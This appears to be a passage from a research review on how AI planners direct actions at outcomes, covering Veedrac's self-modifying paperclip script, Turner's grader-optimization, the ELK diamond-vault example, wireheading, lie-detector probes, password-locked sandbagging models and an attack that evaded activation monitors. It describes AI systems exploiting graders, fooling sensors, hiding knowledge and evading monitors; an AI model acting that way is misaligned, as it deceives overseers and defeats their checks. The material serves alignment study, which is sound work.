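Predicted outcomes might influence what a system does even if it has no outcome evaluator. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), a story with commentary by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, gives an imagined example. The AI in the story is a text predictor that seems harmless. It has no memory between queries and no goals of its own, and each pass through the network can do about as much as ten seconds of human thought. Its developers trained it to predict text and then tuned it to give plausible, informative and honest answers.

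The user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. The user asks for a better way. This time the answer is a short program, which in simplified notation looks like this:

```
1  goal = "get the most paperclips by tomorrow"
2  ideas = ask_model(goal, "list ideas to try")
3  for each idea in ideas:
4      program = ask_model(goal, "write code for this idea")
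5      run(program)
```

Line 2 prompts the same model for a list of ideas. Line 4 prompts it once per idea for a program that carries out the idea, and line 5 runs that program without showing it to anyone.

In the story's official ending, the user reads the script, sees what it would do and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. Or one of the queries might have produced a suggestion to tell later queries how much time remained. In that case, the next piece of code has to rebuild the program that called it to act on the suggestion, and the rebuilt version can keep modifying itself. Copies spread across the available computers until one branch starts storing its results in a database, coordinates its work better than the others and shuts them down.

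Nothing in the story scores consequences. The model gives a single answer to each question, and its tuning rewarded good answers without measuring paperclips. Veedrac remarks at the end that the model "conceived of what the result of the program would be" when it produced the script, so the information about outcomes came from the proposer. That information didn't have to be detailed. The script calls the model by an invented file name, and the printed version misspells a variable, so line 4 would prompt for code without including the idea.

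Whether the script pursues an outcome is a harder question than Veedrac suggests. The script runs every idea and never checks whether any paperclips arrive. Because it ranks nothing, it isn't an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, at least until one branch starts to shut down the others. But it passes a version of the causal test. If every online shop ran out of paperclips and the model had access to that news, line 2 would probably return different ideas, and the script would act differently. This sensitivity to outcomes comes entirely from the model that the script queries.

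The story is weak evidence about how real models behave, because Veedrac stipulates that the model writes this script. But it shows that a system can direct its actions at an outcome even when no evaluator has predicted one. The official ending also assumes that the user reads every program before running it. That was a natural assumption in 2022, but Ammann now describes AI agents that write more software in an hour than teams of people used to write in months.

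### Searching for plans that work

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a more general argument for why Veedrac's story is no accident. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation in which he explained it to the post's author. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. He argues that most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources and power, because those help with almost any hard task. He adds that most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by chance. He locates the danger in the plans themselves, without assuming anything about who made the list or whether anyone will act on it.

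On this view, asking for a plan that works is already asking for a search over consequences, because whether a plan works is a fact about the world rather than its text. The request doesn't specify which component does the searching. If the evaluator ignores outcomes, the proposer must supply plans that tend to work, or the system will be useless for hard problems.

The author imagines an optimistic researcher who replies that people can inspect the plans and reject the unfriendly ones. The author answers that people may be unable to tell which plans are unfriendly, and may have to read a great many before they reach a good one. The author adds that training the system to produce only "reasonable seeming plans" might not help, since the result could be plans that look fine but aren't, which is a direct objection to using a description evaluator as a safeguard.

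How serious these problems are depends on what fraction of the proposed plans are harmful. Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 plans that would all work, and a critic rejects 90% of the harmful ones and none of the good ones.

| Harmful plans among the 1,000 | Harmful plans that pass | Good plans that pass | Share of passing plans that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30 | 700 | 4% |
| 990 | 99 | 10 | 91% |

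The same critic is a useful filter in the first case but nearly worthless in the second, where even a critic that caught 99.9% of harmful plans would leave about 9% of the passing plans harmful. Wentworth's argument is about all *possible* plans, whereas a language model produces plans that resemble human writing, and most human plans for curing cancer don't involve seizing power. But the harder the task, the less likely a familiar plan is to succeed, and the further the proposer has to move from its examples.

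One commenter challenged the argument by replacing curing cancer with winning a chess game against a grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or, at the extreme, taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it fails for chess because existing programs find winning moves without acquiring power. Something other than the argument's structure must therefore explain why curing cancer would be dangerous.

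Others answered that chess and mathematics are isolated from the physical world, whereas founding a company is entangled with it. The first commenter accepted the distinction but asked why the danger should begin at any particular level of difficulty and entanglement. Nobody in the exchange had a way to find that threshold. The chess example shows that searching over consequences is not enough to make a system dangerous, since a chess program considers only the consequences of its moves on the board.

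### One component with the whole problem in it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to Drexler's general approach of splitting an AI system into services. He argued that either the split leaves every service too weak to matter, or one service has enough general intelligence to pose the entire alignment problem by itself. In Veedrac's story, that service would be the text predictor, and calling it a mere proposer would not make it safer.

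davidad accepted that his own design would contain such a component and placed it in the planning step. He argued that formal requirements and model-checking would keep it directed at the right objective. Another participant in the discussion suspected that the dangerous work would happen earlier, when the AI systems building the world model came to understand things that people don't. davidad replied that this step would mostly organise existing science. The ingenuity would go into engineering, which belongs to the planning step and has to pass the checker.

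Drexler's argument allowed each of his services to be superintelligent and relied on the difficulty of colluding when many different systems check one another. A commenter on his proposal argued that even without collusion, and even if each component is well behaved, the organisation as a whole may come under pressure to seek a larger budget. The process of selecting plans could create that pressure if plans with bigger budgets look more promising to the critics.

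Soares's objection concerns which component holds the intelligence, and it applies to both types of evaluator. The two types offer different protection against a proposer that is cleverer than its critics. If the world model represents the harm, davidad's checker can reject a policy whose harm no human would have noticed, whereas an evaluator that reads plan descriptions has to identify the harm unaided.

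### What a critic can catch

Critics could reject Veedrac's script just by reading it, as the user in the story did. They wouldn't need to forecast anything about paperclips, because they can see from the text that the script runs programs that don't exist yet, which leaves most of the plan's steps to be written after approval. By Drexler's standard, the plan is poorly explained and a good candidate for rejection.

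Veedrac anticipates this reply. When the user forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. When the user asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, the advice leads to self-replicating nanotechnology. When the user asks only for help with normal technologies, the work improves computers so much that somebody else builds a dangerous AI. The script breaks an obvious rule, but a critic would have to predict the distant effects of a plan for a faster computer chip to find anything wrong with it. Even an outcome evaluator would need a world model that covers the whole industry.

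Drexler points out that an open agency discards most outputs. This also offers some protection, since a plan that nobody selects has no effect, but how much depends on which plans the critics discard. If their scores are unrelated to harm, the selected plan is as likely to be harmful as one drawn at random, even if the critics discard 99 plans out of 100.

A third reply is that planning differs from executing. A critic commenting on Veedrac's story objected that this distinction is misleading, because carrying out a real plan requires thinking along the way. Veedrac answered that the model in the story generates its actions step by step, and that thinking of a good next action is still different from being an agent that takes it. Both points seem right, though a short loop is enough to connect the text predictor to something that acts, as it was for Karnofsky's program. Drexler's design allows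 for thinking along the way, with small steps and repeated monitoring, but each revision gives the proposer another chance to bring in information about outcomes.

### Where outcome information comes in

| | Proposer | Evaluator | Executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's open agency | World model learned from text | Unspecified | Bounded tasks, with monitoring of results |
| davidad's architecture | Search inside the formal world model | Worst-case check of trajectories | A policy that the checker has already examined |
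| Veedrac's script | Text predictor's expectations about what works | The user, reading the script | Code that queries the proposer again |

The check for outcome-directedness kept the text of every plan the same when the facts changed, so it misses the proposer's contribution. Suppose the clinic's proposer learns that the phone numbers are out of date and writes new drafts that replace the text-message reminders with letters. An evaluator that scores only clarity might choose the letters. The system's choice would then have changed because the consequences changed, even though its evaluator predicted nothing. A fair test therefore has to let the proposer write new plans after the facts change.

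A description evaluator can reject any plan that breaks a stated rule or leaves steps to be filled in later. It can't remove the expectations that shaped the plans, or tell apart two plans that read equally well but have different effects. An outcome evaluator can tell them apart if its world model predicts the difference, but what it rejects depends on the requirements people gave it.

Neither type of evaluator controls the executor merely by approving a plan. If the approved plan is to hire a contractor to supply the paperclips, the outcome depends on what the contractor does. davidad checks the policy that will actually run, which is possible only if a computer can analyse the executor. Drexler limits each executor's task and budget and monitors the results.

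## Diamond-making planners: what happens when plans are chosen for their grade

In 2022 Alex Turner argued that scoring plans by their predicted outcomes gives developers much less control than they might expect. His example is an AI system meant to make as many diamonds as possible. An *actor* (a proposer with an aim of its own) suggests plans, and a *grader* (an outcome evaluator) predicts how many diamonds each plan would yield. Turner supposes that training succeeds and the actor finds the plans with the highest grades, exactly as designed. He claims that this actor cares about evaluations of diamond-making rather than diamonds. He calls this *grader-optimization*.

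An actor that wants high grades will propose plans that would make diamonds as long as only those plans get high grades. If it finds a plan that the grader overrates, it will count that plan as a success, even though the plan would be useless to an actor that wanted diamonds.

Some readers took the claim too broadly, and in December 2022 Turner clarified that he did not object to every system that contains a grader. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer, but he would be one if his only goal in life were to carry out the plan he would rate as the most fun. A grader-optimizer also doesn't have to tamper with a physical grader. The grading rule could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan if he thought about it for a while. The actor can't bribe Einstein, who is dead, but it could choose a plan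 containing an argument that would have misled him.

### Why a forecast is still a score of the plan

Let M(p) be the outcome that the world model predicts for plan p, and let U count the diamonds in that outcome. The grade is then:

grade(p) = U(M(p))

Let R(p) be what would really happen. The developers want a plan with a high U(R(p)), and the grade differs from that by an error, e(p):

U(M(p)) = U(R(p)) + e(p)

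M and U are fixed during the search, so the grade depends only on p. The same is true of the description evaluator's s(p), although M was built to match the world. A search for the highest grade favours both plans that would yield many diamonds and plans with a large positive error, and one cannot tell from the grade alone which kind it has found. This is the *optimizer's curse*, in which comparing more options makes it more likely that the winner's value has been overestimated.

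Suppose that sound plans yield between 0 and 100 carats of diamond, with all amounts equally likely, and that M predicts these yields perfectly. One plan in a thousand triggers a fault that makes M predict a million carats, although the plan would yield nothing. The system draws plans at random and selects the one with the highest grade.

| Plans compared | Chance that the selected plan exploits the fault | Average real yield |
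|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 carats |
| 10 | 1% | 90 carats |
| 100 | 10% | 90 carats |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37 carats |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01 carats |

Comparing ten plans is much better than taking the first one, but comparing 1,000 usually leads to choosing a plan that makes no diamonds, even though M is right about 99.9% of plans.

Turner's actor can study the grader and design a plan to exploit a fault so rare that drawing plans at random would never hit it. He personally estimated about a 95% chance that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about a 90% chance even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor. He doubted that improving the grader along with the actor would help. Judging a plan is often easier than inventing one, but that advantage may disappear if the inventor knows how the judge works and designs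 the plan to mislead it.

Another remedy is to set a threshold and pick at random among the plans that pass. In the example, a random pick from the plans graded above 90 carats would select a faulty one only about 1% of the time, however many plans the system considered. Turner objected that for ambitious goals, many of the plans above a high threshold might still be terrible. The remedy works only if good plans are much more common than overrated ones. If one plan in a million were good and one in a thousand were overrated, 99.9% of the plans that passed would be overrated.

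The table also bears on whether the system is outcome-directed. If the yield of a sound plan falls and M includes the change, the plan's grade falls and the system may choose another. The faulty plan's grade of a million carats doesn't depend on its real effects, so it stays the same if they change. A wide search can therefore lead an outcome evaluator to select plans for reasons unrelated to their outcomes.

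### The child who works for his mother's marks

Turner compares two ways a mother might reform a son who has been getting into trouble at school. *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well, while *evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first both boys do their homework, and the mother has no reason to prefer one to the other.

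Evaluation-child makes decisions by consulting a mental model of his mother, which pictures the consequences of each plan and gives the plan a mark. As he grows cleverer, he notices quirks in this model. His mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that keep him near the gym teacher get slightly better marks, and he spends a little less effort on his work. Eventually he finds that writing a series of strange symbols on a blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, makes the model return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He has been aiming for high marks from the model all along. Value-child, who is just as clever, has no reason to write the symbols because they would not help him work hard.

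Value-child can still make mistakes. One reader imagined him reading popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. He argued only that value-child would not be looking for plans he overrates, and that an intelligent person in his position would try to avoid them.

The argument concerns what the finished agent is trying to do, not whether grades were used to train it. A mother might praise her son whenever he works hard, and he might come to care about the work without caring about the praise. Turner holds that rewards in reinforcement learning can act in this way, by strengthening the habits of thought that preceded them. A commenter gave the example of a simulated agent trained on human feedback to do a backflip. The agent may simply do backflips, without tracking what its judges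 would say. Experiments are needed to show how far approval as a training signal shapes an agent's aims in practice.

### A grader that nobody can fool

One of Turner's readers objected that the argument proved too much. Suppose a grader gives a score of 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one extremely specific way, and 0 to every other plan:

grade(p) = 1 if p is the specified plan, and 0 otherwise

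A search for the highest grade then finds the plan its designer had in mind. Turner accepted the point. Applying the rule requires no prediction and no inference from a plan's text to its value, so no unwanted plan can score well by mistake. But the search contributes nothing, because the designer had already written down the answer. Turner therefore narrowed his claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves. He said nobody knows how to build an agent that searches all plans for acting in the real world, picks one that people could not have specified, and reliably gives them what they wanted.

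This grader is a description evaluator at its most restrictive. A list of 50 approved plans would be safe for the same reason and would leave some choice. Suppose the designer replaces the list with a general rule, such as accepting any plan that has a costed budget and breaks no law, so that the evaluator can accept plans the designer has never seen. The rule treats some features of the text as signs of a good plan, and a proposer can produce those features without the quality they usually indicate. A description evaluator avoids the world model's errors because it makes no forecast, but if it accepts unfamiliar plans, it has errors of its own that a search can find.

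An exception is a task in which the text alone determines success. A correct program for checking mathematical proofs can accept a proof that no person could have written, but it will never accept an invalid one. The same is true of a program that checks proposed solutions to a Rubik's Cube. A description evaluator can support a wide search in such cases. The text of a plan does not determine whether it would produce diamonds, because that also depends on the state of the mines and machines.

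A commenter suggested a way to keep the strict text match without requiring the designer to know the answer. The grader would simulate an ideal process of human deliberation to work out the best program for the AI to run. It would then give a score of 1 only to a plan to run this program and shut down. Turner thought the idea would work if a literal comparison of texts were enough, but he doubted that it would be, because the same text might do something else if the actor ran it in a different programming language. The grader would then have to account for the actor as well as the text, which would again make deception possible.

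These graders also get their information about consequences from different sources. If someone takes away the chair, the bubble-gum grader still selects the same plan. Any success it has depends on what its designer knew when writing the rule, as with the thermostat. In the commenter's version, the simulated deliberation predicts consequences and the text match only passes on its conclusion.

### Rohin Shah's replies

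The alignment researcher Rohin Shah agreed that the argument was an important warning about systems that search a large space of plans. He disagreed that developers should therefore avoid building such systems, and asked what the alternative was. The mother has to instil the value of hard work somehow. She might end up with a son who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Developers who want an agent to value diamonds face a similar problem. If they mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones during training and reward the agent for producing the pictures, it may learn to want those instead. If they reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with quartz.

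Turner replied that an agent does not need perfect values, because it is not searching for the cases in which its values are wrong. If a value lost one of the many influences that make it up, the agent might only fail to adjust its plans in some situations. Shah answered that he was worried about a different kind of error, one that directs the search from the start. An agent that values pictures of diamonds, for example, uses all its intelligence to get pictures. Another commenter added that the conflict between the programmer and the AI exists in both designs, but readers can forget it in the story about values because the programmer no longer appears there.

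Turner's second objection was that grader-optimization makes parts of an agent work against each other, because the actor looks for faults in the grader while the grader tries to withstand them. A commenter who sided with him claimed that any such agent would, on reflection, abandon the design in its own interest. Shah offered AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, as a counterexample. AIXI chooses actions to maximise a reward that comes from outside it. It has no other standard for judging that reward mistaken, so by its own standard it would gain nothing from giving up the pursuit of reward. The commenter conceded the point. AIXI still conflicts with people who wanted the reward to stand for something else, but Shah argued that an agent with badly instilled values conflicts with its designers in the same way.

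The commenter then argued that developers of a grader-optimizer must both give the actor the intended aim and build a grader that the actor cannot exploit, whereas an agent that values diamonds directly requires only the first. Shah thought both tasks depended on accurately judging the plans an AI produces. He reasoned that developers who can do this already have a robust grader, and that those who cannot will reward the wrong plans and instil the wrong values. He called this reasoning very loose, because training might tolerate a judge that is right 80% of the time, while a grader that the actor is trying to exploit might have to be over 99% reliable. The disagreement depends mainly on the size of this difference in tolerance, and neither side had evidence about it.

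Shah also thought grader-optimizers had an advantage because developers need not decide in advance what they want. If people are unsure whether diamonds or sapphires are better, a grader can give the highest score to plans that help them decide. By the end of their discussion, the two agreed that neither design was obviously more promising, although the commenter still preferred instilled values.

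### Seeking the score or seeking the outcome

The exchange also produced a distinction that applies to outcome evaluators in general. The commenter split the grader into a predictor, M, and a scoring rule for outcomes, U. A grader-optimizer wants to maximize U(M(p)), the score the grader assigns to plan p. An agent that instead wants to maximize U(R(p)), the score the real outcome would deserve, is not a grader-optimizer, although it consults M because it has no direct access to R.

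Suppose M counts a diamond twice if it is in front of a mirror. An agent that wants high scores will buy mirrors once it discovers this, and it has a reason to search M for similar faults. An agent that wants real diamonds will instead try to correct M, or at least ignore what M predicts about mirrors. Until they discover the fault, the two agents may choose the same plans.

The second agent needs some way to learn that M is unreliable, such as counting the diamonds after each plan or noticing that a forecast is too good to be true. A simple loop that generates plans, applies M and takes the maximum does neither, so it will buy the mirrors if its search comes across them, without wanting anything. One commenter pointed out that such a loop predicts the results of running a given plan, but not the results of choosing plans by this method. An agent that could also predict the results of its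 method might foresee that a very wide search would select an overrated plan, and so search less widely.

Overrated plans are also not necessarily dangerous. Another critic of Turner's argument noted that the danger of an actor interfering with a grader in the world is separate from the danger of misleading a calculation in the actor's own head. For example, the mirrors only waste money, and the symbols on the blackboard only take up an afternoon. Turner replied that open-ended tasks are much harder to grade because more can happen in them. That makes errors more likely, but it does not show that plans exploiting those errors tend to do harm.

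### A vault that is safe on camera

In Turner's example, the grader makes a wrong prediction. An evaluator can also reward the wrong plan when its prediction is accurate, if it predicts the wrong thing. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describe an imaginary building that protects a diamond from theft. The building has so many sensors and mechanical defences that its owners cannot operate it themselves, so an AI system does it for them. The system chooses its plans in three steps:

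1. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs the footage that the camera would record next.
2. A second model, trained on human ratings of predicted footage, estimates how good the new footage would look to a person.
3. A search looks for the sequence of actions with the highest estimated rating.

People may be unable to follow a plan's actions, but they can watch the predicted footage and see whether the diamond is on its pedestal. If V(p) is the footage predicted for plan p and H is the rating people give that footage, the plan's score is H(V(p)).

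Suppose H is 1 if the diamond is visible and 0 if it isn't, and thieves have a 60% chance of success if the system does nothing. The system can also put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera.

| Plan | Chance that the footage shows the diamond | Chance that the diamond is there |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40% | 40% |
| Lock the doors | 90% | 90% |
| Put a photograph in front of the camera | 100% | 40% |

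The evaluator uses the middle column, so the photograph gets a full score, higher than the locks. Every prediction in the table is correct, but the evaluator is at fault because it scores a predicted *observation* instead of the predicted *state* of the vault.

This system is outcome-directed, but the outcome it pursues is an image on a camera. If a guard were likely to remove the photograph, the predicted footage would change and the system would look for a way to keep the image in place. The vault is more worrying than the mirrors because the photograph produces the footage the grader predicted, while a plan that exploits a false prediction doesn't produce the predicted outcome. A more capable system could therefore produce the footage more reliably.

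The owners could install more cameras and point some of them at one another. Christiano and colleagues consider this sensible but not enough, since a sufficiently capable planner might find a way to fool all the sensors at once. An inspector who visits the vault and writes a report is one more sensor, and in the worst case the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself. The owners could also refuse to use any plan they do not understand, however good its predicted results. Christiano and colleagues note that this would avoid the risk, but they worry that selecting incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences may be so effective that someone will do it anyway.

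### Scoring the state of the world

The idea of scoring states instead of observations is older than the vault. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) responds to Ring and Orseau's argument about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations with any others. An agent that maximises observed reward can get the maximum at every step by using the box, and on average it will get less without it. Once the agent is confident enough that the box exists, it uses the box and neglects the world.

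Hibbard proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility from the hidden states, z, that the model infers:

utility(history) = Σ_z P(z | history, model) × u(history, z)

This has the same form as the outcome formula, with the inferred state of the world in place of a plan's result. He compared it to his concern for his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cared how they were, so he had reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them.

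His first example has three variables that switch between true and false in a regular pattern, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent normally observes two of them and earns a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but it would then lose track of the pattern. After 70 steps without real observations, the chance that no slip has occurred is below one half. The agent predicts that overwriting would make its guesses less accurate, so it leaves its observations alone.

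In the vault example, Hibbard's approach would use the right-hand column of the table and choose the locks. He demonstrated the approach with two small examples but did not prove that it works for a broad class of agents. The first example also depends on the pattern's random slips, because without them an agent that had learned the pattern would no longer need to observe anything.

Later work found other gaps. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that state-based utility functions do not guarantee that an agent will avoid deluding itself, because some of them directly reward self-delusion. It also considers agents that learn the right utility function from evidence, which might tamper with the evidence so that it points to a function that is easier to satisfy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) favours model-based utility functions but acknowledges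 that errors in the environment model cause errors in the utility. This is Turner's problem again, because a score of predicted states is still U(M(p)), which handles the photograph example but not the mirrors example.

An agent may also be unable to tell from its past rewards whether they depended on observations or states. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent with two plausible models. In one, the reward is whatever number someone enters at a keyboard or a simple function of a camera's pixels, while in the other it is how satisfied the human operators are. An ordinary agent could benefit from tampering once to find out which model is correct. A sufficiently pessimistic agent judges each plan by the plausible model that gives it the lowest value. In the vault, it would score the photograph at 40% and the locks at 90%, so it would lock the doors.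 Like davidad's worst-case check, this approach fails if the agent doesn't consider the correct model plausible.

### Finding the diamond inside the predictor

To score states, a designer must find the relevant ones in the system's learned model. Hibbard's example is a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. He assumed that some algorithm could match "John Smith" and his health to structures in the learned model. In a smaller example of his, this matching is easy because only one variable is unobserved. In a large neural network, a designer can't simply look up the variable for the diamond.

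Christiano and colleagues call their version of this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. If the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after someone tampers with it, its calculations must somehow account for the tampering. The researchers propose adding a *reporter*, a component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The owners would train the reporter on simple cases where people know the right answer and hope that it also answers correctly in difficult ones.

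Two different kinds of reporter could pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether it is inside the vault. The *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted footage. Both are right whenever people can tell what happened, so both fit that training data equally well. If the photograph is good enough to fool a person, the translator answers that the diamond may be gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. Mistakes in the human labels favour the simulator, because it reproduces them.

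ARC wanted a training method that would work however the predictor reasoned. Christiano and colleagues developed ideas through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible case where it would fail. They found counterexamples to each method they examined in detail, including richer training data and penalties meant to favour the translator.

Turner's objection would apply even to a perfect translator. He considers it grader-optimization to search for plans that make an ELK reporter output that the diamond is in the room. A perfect translator accurately reports what the predictor represents, but a wide search can still find plans whose outcomes the predictor gets wrong.

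### Progress since 2021

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a competition for solutions, and in one round it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded a total of $70,000 to eight of them. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists among the honourable mentions a strategy that starts from two situations with identical predicted footage, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so training could reward a reporter whose answers differ. But a reporter could also give different answers by responding to some irrelevant hidden detail.

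The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then changed its approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an attempt to separate predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to. Anomaly detection is meant to detect when a model has reached a familiar prediction in an unfamiliar way, which might not require fully translating the model's knowledge.

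Experiments on language models have made more visible progress, though on easier versions of the problem. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's internal states often encode whether a statement is true, even when the model outputs something false. Researchers can often read this signal with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the internal activations. Some methods find it without labelled answers, but researchers have since questioned whether these methods find knowledge or just the most prominent feature in the data.

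Other researchers hide a known fact in a model and test whether they can get it out. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and the model revealed the secret as it continued, so they did not have to look inside the model. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) studies models that perform below their ability unless a prompt contains a password. Training on examples from a weaker model, followed by reinforcement learning with the weaker model as the judge, recovered almost all of the hidden ability.

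Unlike the vault's owners, the researchers in these experiments know the secret and can check the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is closer to the owners' situation. In its method, developers train a model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then ask it in deployment to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern to a level of oversight that nobody could provide in training.

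A planner would also be a harder test of a probe or reporter than most of these tests, because it would choose plans based on the probe's or reporter's answer. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* describes the nearest evidence, an attack in which researchers optimised a model's activations to evade defences that monitor its internal states. The share of harmful cases that the probes caught fell to zero while the harmful behaviour continued.

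## Research ideas judged as text, by forecast and by experiment

A research idea is a plan that describes a method, the experiments that would test it and the result its author hopes to see. Language models can produce hundreds of such plans for a single goal, but testing one properly may take weeks, so researchers have to choose which to try. They can read the proposals, forecast the results, or run the experiments and keep what works. Studies of machine-learning ideas now cover all three approaches, and one study includes scores for the same ideas before and after the experiments.

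### Scores before and after the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started from research ideas collected for an earlier study. Experts in natural language processing had written some of them, and an AI agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the rest. All the ideas were for new ways to prompt language models, such as to reduce bias or improve factual accuracy. Reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from the AI had scored each written proposal from 1 to 10.

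For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one idea. The AI agent produced 24 of the ideas and people produced 19. The researchers named their preferred topics, but the organisers assigned ideas at random so that nobody could pick the most promising proposal. The researchers spent about 103 hours each on average and produced code and a short paper. They could change experimental details such as the datasets, but not the method. 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

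| Mean score out of 10 | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

For a finished project, an effectiveness score of 6 means noticeable improvements over existing methods on some tests, 5 means mixed results and 3 means mostly no improvement. Reviewers had expected the typical AI idea to help somewhat, but the result was closer to no improvement. Their expectations for the human ideas were about right on average.

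The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker. Their lead in effectiveness is statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same project all depend on the same experiment. When each idea counts once, the lead is not significant (p = 0.27).

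Uneven execution could explain some of the drop, since researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human one. However, reviewers rated the two groups almost identically on code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The researchers also replaced studies with human judges in six AI proposals with cheaper automatic scoring, but excluding those proposals did not change the conclusions.

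Proposals can still be a good guide for choosing among ideas when the average score falls, as long as the ideas with better proposals also become the better projects. If every AI idea had lost exactly 1.88 points, their order would have stayed the same, and choosing by proposal score would have picked the best projects. Si and colleagues report the correlation between the proposal and project scores in an appendix, where 1 would mean that the scores rise together exactly and 0 that they have no linear relationship.

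| Correlation between proposal score and project score | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

None of these is strong, and four of the eight are negative. The AI proposals that reviewers found most exciting tended to lead to the less exciting projects.

### Reviewers who assumed success

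The proposals' reviewers were supposed to forecast results, since they had to score expected effectiveness. But when Si and colleagues sorted the written comments, they found that reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Another called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" but said the idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded.

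Assuming success can reverse a ranking. Suppose reviewers compare two invented ideas, each worth 3 points if it fails:

| Idea | Chance that it works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 80% | 6 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4 |
| Bold | 20% | 9 | 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2 |

An outcome evaluator prefers the modest idea. A reviewer who assumes that both ideas will work compares 6 with 9 and prefers the bold one. That reviewer imagines the result that the proposal promised, so the score still depends mainly on the description. If ambitious AI proposals were also the least likely to work, this habit could help explain the negative correlation for excitement. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the comments don't show how any particular reviewer arrived at a score.

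Reviewers of the finished projects also raised problems that reviewers of the proposals had rarely mentioned, such as missing comparisons with existing methods and high computing costs. Some of these problems may have been visible in the proposals. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist, according to the researcher who tried to use it. A description evaluator could catch that by checking a dataset catalogue, without predicting how the project would turn out.

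Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, found a similar weakness in a blind study of 26 pairs. Each pair contained the version of an idea that its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it look up related literature did not prevent this. Some of the rewrites may really have been better, but the judge had no evidence of that because nobody had run them.

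### Forecasters trained on results

An evaluator could instead learn from the results of past experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a language model descriptions of two competing methods and asked which would win on more of a given set of benchmarks. They took the pairs from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions and used the published results as the answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one method published after the model's original training data ended.

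The system was right on 77% of the test pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but a model that guessed afresh each time would score only 25%. It would score 50% if it guessed once per pair and kept the same answer.

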